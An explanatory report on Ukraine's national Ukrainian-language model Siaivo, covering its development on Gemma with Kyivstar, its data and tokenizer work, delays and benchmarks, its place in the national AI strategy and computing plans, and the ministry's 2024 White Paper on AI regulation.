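# Kyivstar's national language model in Ukraine's AI strategy and regulation

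## What is Ukraine's national language model, and how is it being built?

Siaivo is a large language model (LLM) for the Ukrainian language. An LLM is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate text. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation and the telecom operator Kyivstar have been developing Siaivo together since June 2025. The partners first promised a version for December 2025. The ministry's latest plan, from August 2026, is to open a test version to the public in January 2027.

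Kyivstar is Ukraine's largest mobile operator and belongs to the telecoms group VEON, which cites earlier national-language models in Kazakhstan and Pakistan, according to the trade publication Total Telecom. The ministry leads the country's AI policy, and its AI Center of Excellence coordinates work on the model. Danylo Tsvok, then the ministry's Chief AI Officer, said in RBC-Ukraine's *AI with Ukrainian DNA* that the partners are making the core of a product like ChatGPT, not the whole product, and that others can then build assistants and search tools around it.

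Ukrainians chose the model's name, "Siaivo", in a public vote. They submitted more than 3,000 ideas, experts picked ten, and 136,090 people voted in Diia, the state's app for public services. "Siaivo" won with 22,601 votes, about 17% of the total, against 19,546 for the runner-up, "Slovo", according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Siaivo* (2026). Ukrinform's *Ukrainians choose 'Siaivo' as name for national AI language model* translates the name as "radiance". Some English texts spell it "Syaivo".

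### Who does the work and who pays

The ministry and Kyivstar signed a memorandum in June 2025. Under it, Kyivstar develops the model, assembles the engineers and finances the project, while the ministry coordinates the experts, prepares the training data and sets the ethical framework, according to *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком* (2026), a report by the business newspaper Ekonomichna Pravda on why the model is late. Kyivstar is to hand the model over to the state after testing. The launch notice, Digital State UA's *Ukraine Joins Global AI Race with Its Own Language Model*, promised "no direct government funding".

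The expected cost is small for a project of this kind. Kyivstar was initially ready to invest $1.5–2 million, and Dmytro Ovcharenko, then the AI Center's chief technology officer, estimated the total at $1.5–8 million, according to dev.ua's *Ukrainian answer ChatGPT* from mid-2025. Kyivstar compared the project to a scientific experiment, whose costs can't be fixed in advance, and undertook to cover all the project's costs. razomua.media's *70,000 Books from Archives and Zero Budget Hryvnias* reports that Oleksandr Bornyakov, acting minister in spring 2026, said the government was not funding the model because every budget hryvnia has to go to defence in wartime. It adds that Kyivstar gets priority access to the model in return for its funding.

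Kyivstar told dev.ua that it would sell services built on the model, some through its own cloud and some installed on clients' machines, which gives it a commercial reason to finish. The ministry is not paying for the model, so it has little to withhold when the project falls behind schedule.

### Why the partners started from Gemma

Everyone involved planned to adapt an existing model rather than train one from scratch, because there is too little Ukrainian text available. An LLM reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. dev.ua put the training data of Llama, Meta's open model, at 1.4 trillion tokens. Malyuk, a Ukrainian text collection that developers often use, has 17 billion, roughly eighty times fewer. An existing model can already process language and contains general knowledge, so the Ukrainian text is needed only to adapt it.

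In early December 2025 the partners announced they would build the model on Gemma, Google's family of models with openly available weights (the numbers a network learns in training). Mykhailo Nestor, Kyivstar's director of digital product development, explained the choice in Developing Telecoms' *Ukraine to build national AI model on Google's Gemma with Kyivstar*. Gemma supports 140 languages, including Ukrainian, and can take in 128,000 tokens at once, enough for a document of about 200 pages. It also comes in several sizes, and other teams had already built good models on it. According to Total Telecom, Tsvok said the choice also depended on how well a model handled Ukrainian from the start and how controllable it was during further training.

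Probably the best of these arguments is that other teams had already made the method work for Ukrainian. The Bulgarian institute INSAIT had adapted Gemma to Bulgarian and then to Ukrainian, and Ukrainian developers had used Gemma for a model named Lapa.

### Fitting the tokenizer to Ukrainian

The technical work starts with the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary. A frequent word has its own entry and counts as one token, while a word without an entry is split into several. The model processes and writes text token by token, so each extra token adds computing time and expense.

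Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages*, ran the same texts in different languages through the tokenizers of six models. English needed 1.23 tokens per word on average and Ukrainian 2.66, so the same request costs more than twice as much in Ukrainian. Grammar explains only part of the gap, since Polish and Czech have similarly rich word endings but need about 2.25 and 2.28 tokens. Ovcharov attributes the difference between these languages and Ukrainian to how little Ukrainian text the models' developers used.

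Gemma's tokenizer handles Ukrainian more efficiently than most. The tokenizer of Gemma 2, an older generation, used about 2.35 tokens per word on Ukrainian news. It split the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" into four pieces, most of them recognisable parts of the word, while the tokenizer of the Chinese model Qwen3 split it into nine. Even at 2.35 tokens per word, a context window of 128,000 tokens holds about 54,000 Ukrainian words, compared with about 104,000 English words at the average rate for English.

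*Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026) shows how much a tokenizer can improve by comparing a vocabulary rebalanced toward Ukrainian with one that OpenAI uses. On 5,000 Ukrainian test words, the share that needed four or more tokens fell from 30.3% to 9.4%, although the new vocabulary was half as large. Kyivstar should expect a smaller improvement, because Gemma's tokenizer, its starting point, already does slightly better on Ukrainian than OpenAI's.

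New tokens are also difficult to add to a finished model. The model stores a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and a new token has none. *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* points out that engineers must therefore adapt the embeddings or retrain the whole model. For the same reason, a tokenizer made for one base model can't be used with the next without further work.

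### Training, and the trial model

The next step after the tokenizer is further pretraining. The engineers take Gemma's weights and continue the kind of training that produced them, now with a large share of Ukrainian text. In this training, the network predicts the next token and a program corrects its weights after each error. Roman Kyslyi, head of the AI Center by June 2026, said in an interview with Шевченко (2026), *Від цього залежить наше майбутнє*, that a model that has seen little of a language puts its words together from scraps and produces stilted phrases. Kyslyi said more living Ukrainian in the data makes natural wording more likely, but expected this to help only in part.

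Pretraining teaches the model to continue text. To teach it to answer questions, the engineers then use supervised fine-tuning, training it on example requests paired with good answers. Once testers have found weak points, the engineers make a final round of adjustments.

Kyivstar is going through this sequence twice. The first pass produced a trial model with 4 billion parameters (or weights), which is small by current standards. Andrii Zhelezniak, who leads the introduction of analytics at Kyivstar, told Економічна правда in June 2026 that the team built it to practise training, testing, tuning and evaluation. A large model takes much longer and costs much more to train, so mistakes on the small one waste less time and money. The second pass is for the large model, which the public is to use.

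Reports disagree about which version of Gemma the national model is built on. The ministry's announcement in Odessa Journal's *A Ukrainian LLM will be trained using Google's Gemma model* names Gemma 3, as does dev.ua's June 2026 report on the prototype, *The Ukrainian language model "Syayvo" has begun to be tested*. Google released Gemma 4 in early April 2026 (Литвин, 2026, *Google випустила Gemma 4*), when work on the trial model was already under way. According to Волошин (2026), in *Україна будує власний «цифровий мозок»*, the team would skip an intermediate size and build the large model on Gemma 4, which meant adapting the finished Ukrainian tokenizer to a new architecture.

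The two accounts are consistent if the trial model uses Gemma 3 and the large one uses Gemma 4. However, in August 2026 InternetUA's *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"* (2026) still named Gemma 3 as the base of the national model as a whole. It may only repeat the original announcement, since Економічна правда's *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво" у січні 2027*, published a day later, mentions an earlier plan to finish a model on Gemma 4.

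### The data

The Ministry of Digital Transformation has called data preparation the most critical phase of the project. In September 2025 it published *Looking for data and experts to develop the Ukrainian Large Language Model*, which asked companies, media, civil society groups and cultural institutions for texts. More than 50 organisations had joined by spring 2026. By August the team was collecting and checking material from about 90 state bodies, research institutions, media and universities, according to InternetUA.

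The largest known contribution is more than 10 terabytes of historical documents, state acts and scholarly works from the State Archives, some of which still have to be digitised. razomua.media equates 10 terabytes with about 70,000 books, or some 140 megabytes a book, but the plain text of a book takes up only about one megabyte. If the count is roughly right, the archives handed over mostly page images, and the text in them might come to about 70 gigabytes, less than Malyuk's 113 gigabytes. The archive would then be valuable more for its content, much of which has never been online, than for its size.

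Extracting text from scans requires human work. InternetUA's *Українців запрошують долучитися до навчання національної мовної моделі «Сяйво»* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the developers asked for volunteers without technical experience. Volunteers work in Label Studio, a web tool for preparing training data. They compare machine-read text with the original scan, correct errors, label text as printed or handwritten, add lines that the software missed and separate fragments that it wrongly joined, for instance in tables. The project team then does a final check of each page.

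The call appeared on 9 November, about a week before an earlier deadline for finishing the large model. Pages that volunteers corrected after that are unlikely to have had much influence on its main training run, unless the run started late. They may be used to train a later version.

### Who checks the model

More than 70 specialists review Siaivo in four committees covering language, culture and history, ethics and law, and science and technology. They check how accurate its Ukrainian is and how well it handles Ukrainian history and culture. They also test whether it invents facts, repeats disinformation or gives biased and discriminatory answers. Automatic benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, are then used to compare it with foreign models.

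Digital State UA's *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model*, a government article from January 2026, calls this an independent expert structure, which overstates its independence. The ministry recruited the experts itself, and its call for applicants offered them places in the working group that develops the LLM or in Kyivstar's project office. The developers consult them as outside specialists, but they are not external auditors.

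### Why the model is late

Mykhailo Fedorov, then First Deputy Prime Minister, announced the first of the postponements, which Interfax-Ukraine's *Beta testing of national LLM planned for spring 2026* (2026) reported. The plans followed each other like this:

| Date of the plan | What it promised | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | A first version by December 2025 | Digital State UA |
| 7 January 2026 | A beta test in spring 2026 | Interfax-Ukraine |
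| 30 March 2026 | A beta release in late spring 2026 | Ministry of Digital Transformation |
| June 2026 | The large model on Gemma 4 finished by mid-November 2026 | Економічна правда |
| August 2026 | A test version by the end of December 2026 and public access in January 2027 | Економічна правда |

The last entry comes from Oksana Ferchuk, who headed the ministry by then. She had met the organisations involved the week before and agreed the timetable with them. She did not expect the launch to be connected with Diia.

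The December 2025 date for the model was hardly realistic. The partners announced their base model only that month, and they expected the first structured text collection and the improved tokenizer in January 2026. Even in mid-2025 the dates did not match, since dev.ua reported a nine-month term, which would have ended in March 2026. The promise of a public test in late spring 2026 was also flawed, because the team had only the small trial model at that point and had never intended it for wide use.

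Волошин attributes the delay to difficulties with data, staff and hardware. Many Ukrainian archives, research papers and state documents are either legally protected or not digitised, so the team had to set up a separate process to anonymise, clean and legally clear its texts. Few people in Ukraine have experience in training LLMs, so Kyivstar had to spend months teaching engineers from neighbouring fields. In 2025 Kyivstar had expected to use Nvidia's graphics processors, at least 64 of them at the peak, but the project moved to Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, and the engineers had to rebuild part of the training process.

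Data problems are the best-supported explanation for the delay. The government had described them by January 2026, and volunteers were still correcting scans in November. Switching to Gemma 4 must also have taken time, but it was sensible if the newer model is as much better as the team believes.

The trial model entered closed testing in June 2026. According to dev.ua, Kyivstar said then that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning were complete, the four committees were evaluating the prototype, and engineers were calibrating its answers. By August, InternetUA reported that the model had passed the closed test (it gives the date as June 2025, evidently a slip for 2026). Neither report gives any scores. A pass on a model of this size mainly shows that the production process works and does not establish the quality of the large model.

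### What is open so far

In November 2025, the Ministry of Digital Transformation promised in *Suggest a name for the Ukrainian language model* that businesses would get the model as open source after the test period. By August 2026, the partners also planned to publish the Ukrainian datasets they made for the model, called Siaivo, and to give developers the technical pipeline for training it further on their own material. They plan to release these along with the base version of Siaivo once testing is over and the state has taken the model. The datasets could stay useful longer than the model because other teams can use them on later base models. How much of the text the partners may legally republish depends on the terms under which they obtained it.

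None of this is out yet, but the ministry has released a benchmark. InternetUA's *Мінцифри сформувало рейтинг ШІ за знанням української мови* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the ministry's AI Center and a group of researchers launched a public ranking of LLMs by their command of Ukrainian, with the results, code and datasets on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. It tests models on translation, reading comprehension, school-leaving exam questions, logic and following instructions.

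The leaders in the first results included a version of Google's Gemma 4 with no added Ukrainian training. Lapa and MamayLM, INSAIT's Ukrainian adaptation of Gemma 3, ranked nearby. MamayLM is in its second release, with sizes of 12 and 27 billion parameters, and INSAIT says the previous release had more than 54,000 downloads. To justify the extra year of work, Siaivo will have to do better in Ukrainian than Gemma 4, the model it starts from, and anyone will be able to check this on the ministry's ranking.

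## Why does Ukraine want its own model, and what part does it play in the national strategy?

The Ministry of Digital Transformation wants AI that Ukraine can run on its own servers. Three projects are meant to make that possible: Siaivo, a state computing facility called the AI Factory, and an AI strategy up to 2030. In February 2026 the ministry promised in *A year of AI-driven transformation* (2026) to present all three that year. By early December the AI Factory had its first equipment, but Siaivo was still unfinished and there was no sign that the Cabinet had approved the strategy.

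### WINWIN and the AI Center of Excellence

WINWIN is Ukraine's strategy for digital development and innovation up to 2030. It appears to date from around the end of 2024, since Економічна правда reported in June 2026 that the decision was made a year and a half earlier. *Strategy for the Digital Development of Innovation Activity in Ukraine until 2030* (2025), an entry in the OECD's policy database, says the strategy aims to help businesses, researchers and government use new technologies.

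The AI strand of WINWIN is the AI Center of Excellence, which the ministry launched in early 2025. The Center lists six goals. The first two are to transform public administration and bring AI into defence. The third, "AI sovereignty", covers the national LLM and the state's own technical infrastructure. The other three concern the AI community, science and the competitiveness of Ukrainian business.

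Danylo Tsvok was the Center's first head, and Roman Kyslyi had taken over by June 2026. Kyslyi had worked at Deloitte and Visa while doing unpaid research on Ukrainian language technology in the evenings. He told Shevchenko that most people in that research community also do unpaid research alongside their jobs.

### The AI strategy that was due in 2025

WINWIN covers innovation in general, so the ministry also planned a separate national AI strategy. In the 2025 article *Why Does Ukraine Need Its Own LLM?*, Fedorov, then head of the ministry, set a goal of completing the strategy by the end of that year. The ministry presented a draft at its 2025 WINWIN Summit, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Presents National AI Strategy*. The ministry released a draft for comment on 30 March 2026 and held a formal public consultation from 15 to 30 June.

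The June text of the Ministry of Digital Transformation's AI strategy to 2030, *Стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні на період до 2030 року*, still has blanks for the date and number of the Cabinet's approval. On 20 August Oksana Ferchuk, who had been minister for about a month, told parliament's digital transformation committee that the ministry was still drafting the strategy, according to the committee's transcript.

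The draft comes with a list of tasks and deadlines, the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Операційний план заходів з реалізації у 2026-2028 роках Стратегії розвитку штучного інтелекту*. One task is to create at least one "competitive" LLM optimised for Ukrainian by December 2026. The plan does not name Siaivo or define "competitive", so the ministry could arguably complete this task with a model that somebody else made. Another task is to create and digitise a national collection of Ukrainian texts for training language models by December 2027, a year after the deadline for the model that would benefit from it. This order is consistent with the trouble Kyivstar and the ministry have had with data.

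### A place in the world's top three

The policy's best-known aim, to be among the world's top three countries in AI, is older than the draft strategy. Denys Shmyhal, then prime minister, said Ukraine wanted to be in the top three for integrating AI-based solutions by 2030 (Ukrinform's *PM: Ukraine aims to be among top three AI leaders by 2030*). He was speaking at an event for the third anniversary of Diia.City, Ukraine's special tax and legal regime for technology companies. Fedorov's article gave the target as the top three "in AI development and in integrating AI into the public sector".

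Ukraine is nowhere near the top three in developing AI, since it is building its national model on one of Google's. It has a more realistic chance of getting there in the use of AI in public services, because Diia already gives the state a single channel to millions of people.

Later ministers narrowed the aim. Fedorov left in early 2026 to become Minister of Defence, and Oleksandr Bornyakov became acting minister, as Digital State UA's *From Digital State to Agentic State* reported. In June, Bornyakov kept the goal of reaching the top three by 2030 but spoke only of AI in the public sector, according to the Judicial and Legal Newspaper's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026). In August, Ferchuk softened the goal further, telling the committee that she would like Ukraine to take "one of the top places" in world rankings of AI readiness and of AI-based public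 services. She said she would measure progress at the end of 2027.

None of these statements specifies a ranking for judging success, but the ministry cites the AI readiness index of Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. Ukraine ranked 40th of 195 countries in December 2025, according to UNN's *Ukraine climbed 14 positions in the global artificial intelligence ranking*. The ministry also reported a rise of 14 places in a December headline, but gave it as 13 in its anniversary article in February.

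At that pace Ukraine would reach third place in about three years, but the pace is unlikely to last. Fedorov said Ukraine scored 99.63% for the digitalisation of public services, ahead of the United States and Britain. That score can barely rise further, and it mostly reflects what Diia achieved before it had any AI. Further progress has to come from Ukraine's weaker areas, and computing infrastructure is an obvious candidate.

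### The "agentic state" and Diia's assistant

Bornyakov described the goal as an "agentic state", which would offer people services before they ask for them. The existing assistant, Diia.AI, is more modest. It has been answering questions and carrying out some services on the Diia portal since autumn 2025. For example, when a user requests an income certificate, it fills in the data and sends the document to the user's email and account.

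By June 2026 more than 350,000 people had used the portal assistant and sent it about two million messages, an average of fewer than six each, according to the Judicial and Legal Newspaper. A second assistant, which the ministry added to the Diia mobile app in May, reached about three million people in its first month, or one in eight of Diia's 24 million users. They used it to obtain official extracts and pay fines. The assistants make services easier to order, but the state does not yet provide these services without being asked.

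Diia.AI runs on Google's Gemini, as Tsvok said in the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *AI agents, WIN-WIN partnerships and a homegrown LLM* (2026). Gemini is a closed model that Google operates, whereas anyone can download Gemma, the model Siaivo is built on. Ukraine's most visible public AI service therefore has the kind of dependence on a foreign provider that the national model was supposed to avoid.

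It is unclear whether Siaivo will replace Gemini in Diia.AI. Tsvok told RBC-Ukraine that the ministry would put the model into Diia.AI first and later into an AI tutor in Mriia, the state's school app. On 10 August 2026, InternetUA still described Siaivo as the future basis for both, and for tools for analysing legislation. A day later, Економічна правда quoted Ferchuk as saying, "I don't think it will be connected with Diia."

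The two reports may not conflict. The newspaper had asked Ferchuk whether people would reach the model through the app or through a separate interface, so her answer may concern only the launch. Siaivo could still work behind Diia.AI later, but Ferchuk did not promise this to the committee that month. She said the model was for people who build products for Ukrainian use, and that the ministry was comparing which models worked better in the cloud and which on its own hardware. If the ministry takes that comparison seriously, Siaivo's use in Diia will depend on how well it performs.

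### The case for a sovereign model

Fedorov's article first argued that having its own LLM would give Ukraine control of its data, because it could run AI services without storing data abroad or in insecure jurisdictions. The committee's questions about the Mriia app in August showed that this concern is real. Kira Rudik, an MP, asked which LLM the app used and how it protected information about children. Deputy minister Valeriia Koval answered that Mriia used Google. Koval said the AI receives teaching materials or marks without names, and Mriia's internal system then connects the results to individual pupils. Another committee member asked where the state kept the combined records, and Ferchuk offered to prepare a separate explanation.

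Running AI in Ukraine would reduce this problem, but it doesn't require a new model. The ministry could install an unmodified Gemma on a Ukrainian server, and the data would stay in the country. The ministry is also building a filter to remove personal data from anything it sends to an AI system, which would make foreign models safer to use.

Servers in Ukraine are under Ukrainian law, but they are also within range of Russian missiles. *Ukraine plans domestic AI computing capacity with Kyivstar* (Lo Nostro and Marchandon, 2026) cites Microsoft's Jeff Bullwinkel, who said that Ukrainian data was moved to data centres across Europe after the invasion to protect it from Russian strikes.

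The argument from language and history is more specific to Siaivo. Kyslyi told Shevchenko that the internet contains more Russian text than Ukrainian, so Russian propaganda gets into the training data of ordinary models. More good Ukrainian text would reduce the propaganda's share. This is plausible, and the material from the State Archives could give Siaivo knowledge that other models lack. But Siaivo starts from Gemma's weights, which already reflect Google's training data. Further training can outweigh some of that influence without erasing it. The only good test is to ask Siaivo and Gemma the same questions about contested history and compare the answers.

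Fedorov argued that Ukraine collects battlefield data no other country has and could use an LLM to draw conclusions from it. Oleksandr Komarov, Kyivstar's chief executive, told Lo Nostro and Marchandon that the military was the biggest consumer of Ukrainian AI and that "you cannot run military computing somewhere outside". His point is a strong reason for domestic computers and for models that work without a foreign company's servers, but it does little to show that Ukraine needs Siaivo in particular. The draft operational plan has twelve defence tasks, including a secure store of military data, a protected code repository and systems of AI agents to support commanders' decisions, but none mentions the national LLM. A general model trained on archives and library collections may help with Ukrainian-language reports, but Fedorov said that its training data would exclude sensitive information.

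The last argument for the model is independence from foreign providers. The project looks weakest here at first sight, because the base model is Google's, the partners planned to train on Google's cloud, and the AI Factory uses Nvidia's technology. In its anniversary article, the ministry openly named Google, Meta and Nvidia among its partners in laying the foundation for sovereign AI.

Google can change the price or terms of Gemini, or retire the version that Diia.AI uses. Once the Ukrainian state has Siaivo's weights on its own machines, it can keep running the model whatever Google does. That independence is most of what a government needs in a crisis. To develop each new generation, though, Ukraine would still depend on Google or another company that publishes its weights.

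Ukraine could run an unmodified Gemma just as independently. Siaivo adds Ukrainian training data, a tokenizer that makes Ukrainian text cheaper to process, and a team in Ukraine that has learned to do this work. The case for the project therefore depends largely on how much better or cheaper Siaivo is than the models Ukraine can already download.

### Are existing models already good enough?

The best public evidence is the ministry's August 2026 ranking, the Ukrainian LLM Leaderboard. The AI Center built it with the Ukrainian Catholic University and lang-uk, a volunteer initiative for Ukrainian language technology. Most international benchmarks are in English, and some tested Ukrainian only on machine-translated questions, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Якість роботи LLM з українською мовою почали оцінювати за єдиною методикою* (2026). Machine translation can hide the mistakes that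 matter to Ukrainian readers, such as phrases copied from Russian.

The leaderboard combines existing tests with new ones. According to InternetUA, they include international tests such as FLORES-200 for translation and MMLU for knowledge, and the Ukrainian ZNO-Eval, which uses school-leaving exam questions. The article lists the leading models by average rank but doesn't give their scores. Average rank is based on a model's place on each test, so it shows the order of the models but not how far apart their scores are.

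The models' strengths varied by task. The 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 was especially good at following instructions and solving logic problems. Of the two models adapted to Ukrainian, Lapa had some of the best results in translation, and MamayLM did well in translation and logic. Extra Ukrainian training seems to help most with the language itself, while a newer base model improves reasoning. Without any Ukrainian adaptation, Gemma 4 caught up with MamayLM, which is built on the previous generation of Gemma. The comparison slightly favours Gemma 4, though, because the testers let it write out intermediate steps before answering.

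Lapa may also have an advantage because its lead developer, Yurii Paniv, designed the evaluation method with Dmytro Chaplynskyi, and its team had used the same method while training the model. Teams that can see a test during training tend to make choices that suit it, even unintentionally. Paniv told Delo.ua that the evaluation was meant to find out which models suit which tasks and where gaps remain in Ukrainian. The code and data are public, so others can rerun the tests.

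These results suggest that existing models are already good enough for much of what the state wants to do in Ukrainian. In June, Kyslyi conceded that it is hard to compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's large models on answer quality, and said open models were already good enough for most tasks. He gave the example of Gemma 4, a small model that he said gives decent answers unmodified and can give the right ones when connected to the right sources. One of his priorities was therefore to publish more open data, which would help any model, not only Siaivo.

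He answered the obvious objection by saying that data matters more than the quality of answers, and that personal data in particular has to stay in Ukraine. That is a good defence of local AI in general. In January 2026, Digital State UA made a more demanding promise for Siaivo itself, saying the goal was "not symbolic independence, but competitiveness" with other open models in global rankings. Lower costs could also justify Siaivo, if it matches Gemma 4's answers while using fewer tokens. The leaderboard's developers plan to add the cost of using models in Ukrainian, along with ethics and public-sector tasks such as work with regulations and personal data. These additions would test the government's case much better than the current benchmarks do.

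The ambitions around the model have also been criticised as too large. dev.ua's *"Digital" is no longer trendy, now the state must be "agentive"* wrote that the ministry's early drafts of the AI strategy "border on fantasy", with a target of 90% of Ukrainians having AI skills by 2030 and AI lessons from kindergarten. Tsvok responded to such doubts by saying that the top-three goal is both ambitious and realistic because Ukraine has AI talent and works fast. The delays to Siaivo and to the strategy itself weaken the claim that Ukraine works fast. Економічна правда made a better case for starting during the war, arguing that a country that waited for peace would have to catch up from far behind.

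### Computing power at home

Ukraine has few servers suited to AI, which it needs to host its own model. In August 2025 Fedorov announced the AI Factory as the first state-owned AI infrastructure, with computing clusters and data storage, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches national AI infrastructure for public use* (2025). The ministry is developing it with Nvidia. A year later Ferchuk told the committee that staff had installed the equipment and begun their first experiments, and that the ministry was preparing to use it to offer services to other government bodies.

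Under the draft operational plan, the full "Sovereign AI Factory" would not enter service until December 2028. The plan also describes a hybrid system with several clouds, so some of the work may still run on outside providers' machines.

The draft strategy would raise computing power from 0.1 to 50 petaflops by 2030, according to dev.ua's *"AI Factory", 30,000 specialists and 500 times more powerful calculations*. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. One Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs about one petaflop at the precision common in AI training, so about fifty of them would meet the target. If the ministry counts at the higher precision used for ranking supercomputers, it would take about 750. Either number would be enough to run a model of Siaivo's kind for many state services, but far too few to train a leading model from scratch.

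Kyivstar also wants to build computing capacity for AI in Ukraine, and signed a memorandum on this with the Economy Ministry at the Ukraine Recovery Conference in Gdansk in June 2026. Komarov told Lo Nostro and Marchandon that the first phase could need at least 3–5 megawatts and tens of millions of dollars, with financial backing from VEON, Kyivstar's parent company. That much electricity could power roughly 2,000 to 3,500 H100-type chips. Komarov admitted that Ukraine's demand for AI computing was still limited, but he hoped to serve local companies too small to interest the global cloud providers. If the plan succeeds, Kyivstar, which is paying for the national model, could also own much of the hardware on which Ukrainians run it.

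In October Ferchuk added a third plan, for a large sovereign AI data centre. The ministry intends to hold a competitive tender for investment funds and private companies, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine's Digital Transformation Ministry to build major AI data center* (2026). Researchers and state engineers would use the centre to experiment with frontier models and with specialised models for sensitive state and defence data. Ferchuk called it a vital part of sovereignty. The article gives no size, price or opening date. For secure data centres with their own reliable power supply, the draft operational plan requires only a working group and a list of priority sites by December 2028.

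## What approach to regulation did the 2024 White Paper set out?

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation chose how to regulate AI before it began work on a national model. Under what it calls the bottom-up approach, voluntary tools come first, and a binding law modelled on the EU AI Act follows once companies and the state have had time to prepare. The ministry presented a roadmap in October 2023 and explained the approach in detail in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine* in June 2024.

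The ministry published the White Paper as a "Version for Consultation" and invited comments for three months. The paper is not law, and the ministry noted that it does not count as a public policy document under Ukraine's law on law-making. The ministry wanted a revised version to become a guide that the state and business both accepted. In practice, the consultation version has largely served as that guide. Ukraine's contact point at the OECD described it in the OECD's *White Paper on AI Regulation in Ukraine* (2025) as "a key AI policy framework".

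A committee of business people, scientists and educators at the ministry drew up the roadmap, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Artificial intelligence regulation in Ukraine* (2023). The people who worked on the approach also considered relying on existing laws alone, but decided that Ukraine would eventually need a special law on AI. The White Paper cites a Kantar survey in which 45% of Ukrainians wanted such a law, 14% opposed one and 41% were undecided.

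### How the EU AI Act works

The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. Olha Petriv and Olena Spesyvtseva, lawyers at the Ukrainian NGO Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law (CEDEM), describe four levels in *Міжнародні підходи до розвитку ШІ та принципів відповідальності за використання* (2025). The Act bans some practices, such as manipulating people's decisions without their awareness. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure or educational assessment, must meet requirements on data, transparency and cybersecurity. The main duty at the third level is openness, so a chatbot's users must know they are talking to a machine. Most other systems pose little or no risk, and their providers have few duties. Fines for the worst violations reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, as the technology lawyer Vladyslav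 Kaprytsia notes in *ШІ у вашому продукті* (2026).

### Three goals and two stages

The ministry wanted its approach to keep Ukrainian business competitive, protect human rights and integrate Ukraine into the EU. It said all three goals were equally important, but admitted that the first two conflict, because more safeguards against rights violations mean more obligations for whoever develops or uses AI. It did not think any approach could fully satisfy both. Its main worry about rights was discrimination by systems that have learned prejudices from their training data and may help to decide who gets a job, a loan or state aid.

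The first stage was to last two to three years. Fedorov, the minister at the time, wrote in the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's AI road map seeks to balance innovation and security* that it would involve "no mandatory requirements or penalties". Companies would get tools to prepare for later rules, and officials would gain experience by helping them. In the second stage, Ukraine would adopt a law similar to the EU AI Act. Some provisions, probably those that impose obligations on the great majority of AI systems, would take effect later than others.

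Under the two stages, businesses therefore get help immediately, but citizens get enforceable rights against AI systems only later, even if the ministry ranked these goals equally.

The White Paper's "possible implementation timeline" shows a draft law in 2024, 20% of the EU AI Act in 2026 and 50% in 2027. The October 2023 roadmap has the same figures. Neither document explains the percentages, which probably refer to the share of the Act's provisions that Ukrainian law would contain. The White Paper's timeline gives no date for the remaining 50%.

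The ministry soon abandoned these dates. It had proposed to start drafting as soon as the EU finally adopted its Act, which happened the same month the White Paper came out. By December 2024 it planned to start only in 2027, according to Oleksandr Burmagin of Ukraine's broadcasting regulator in dev.ua's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation is not in hurry*. In October 2025, in *AI regulation* (2025), the ministry gave 2027 as the target for a culture of self-regulation and 2030 for putting EU standards into law. It attributed both stages to the White Paper, which has no 2030 date. A working group began preparing a bill in June 2026, about two years later than the White Paper proposed but earlier than the ministry had planned in the meantime.

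### The case for waiting

The ministry first argued that nobody had much experience of regulating AI. Lawmakers writing rules for online shopping could adapt principles that had long governed ordinary trade. Data protection law had a similar history, going back to paper files in hospitals and libraries. Modern AI had no such offline predecessor, so legislators were "starting almost from scratch". The ministry thought it unwise for Ukraine to be among the first to regulate AI, and proposed the rule "learn from other people's mistakes, not your own."

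Its second argument was about money and staff. The ministry believed an AI law would need a regulator that could quickly order a company to stop a violation, because courts are too slow. While a case waits for a judge, people can keep viewing illegal images of a child, and an AI system that discriminates can repeat the harm many times. But a regulator needs a budget, experts and a separate law to establish it. Britain was planning to spend £10 million just on preparing its existing regulators for AI, and the ministry saw no chance of finding even a proportionate sum during the war.

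The White Paper argued that a law without such a regulator would protect nobody, because the state could not trace all the offenders, let alone fine them. Oleksandr Bornyakov, then deputy minister, added that "drastic moves" could slow the sector's development (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine*, 2024).

Later events in the EU support the first argument. According to Burmagin, the ministry said in late 2024 that a Ukrainian law might have to be rewritten if the EU changed its approach. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Before the postponement, a research fellow quoted in European Pravda's *What regulatory changes in AI should Ukraine prepare for?* (2026) saw the planned delay as a chance for Ukrainian companies to prepare without haste. The fellow warned against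 ignoring European standards, but also against imposing strict rules too early, which could stifle Ukraine's AI sector.

Lack of money was a good reason not to create a regulator in 2024, but nothing in the two-to-three-year plan ensured that funds would be available in 2026 or 2027. In spring 2026 the war still left no state money even for the national model. If a useful law requires a regulator, its date depends more on the budget than on how well companies have prepared.

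### Why the law was to follow the EU's

Ukraine is a candidate for EU membership, and candidates must align their laws with the EU's. The ministry wrote that it had "no moral right" to obstruct the Ukrainian people's goal of joining just to give one part of the digital economy an advantage.

The ministry also had a commercial argument. A survey of 219 AI companies in Ukraine found that 125 (57%) had their headquarters abroad, which the ministry took as a sign that the industry works mainly for international markets. Another 34 companies (about 15%) helped to build other firms' AI products, and an EU firm would hesitate to use a partner whose work could get it fined. The ministry argued that Britain and Japan could design their own rules because they have large domestic markets and no EU accession commitments.

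The 57% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it is based on where companies have their head offices, not where they sell. The ministry also did not say how many of those offices were in the EU. An American firm with engineers in Kyiv, for example, may have few European customers.

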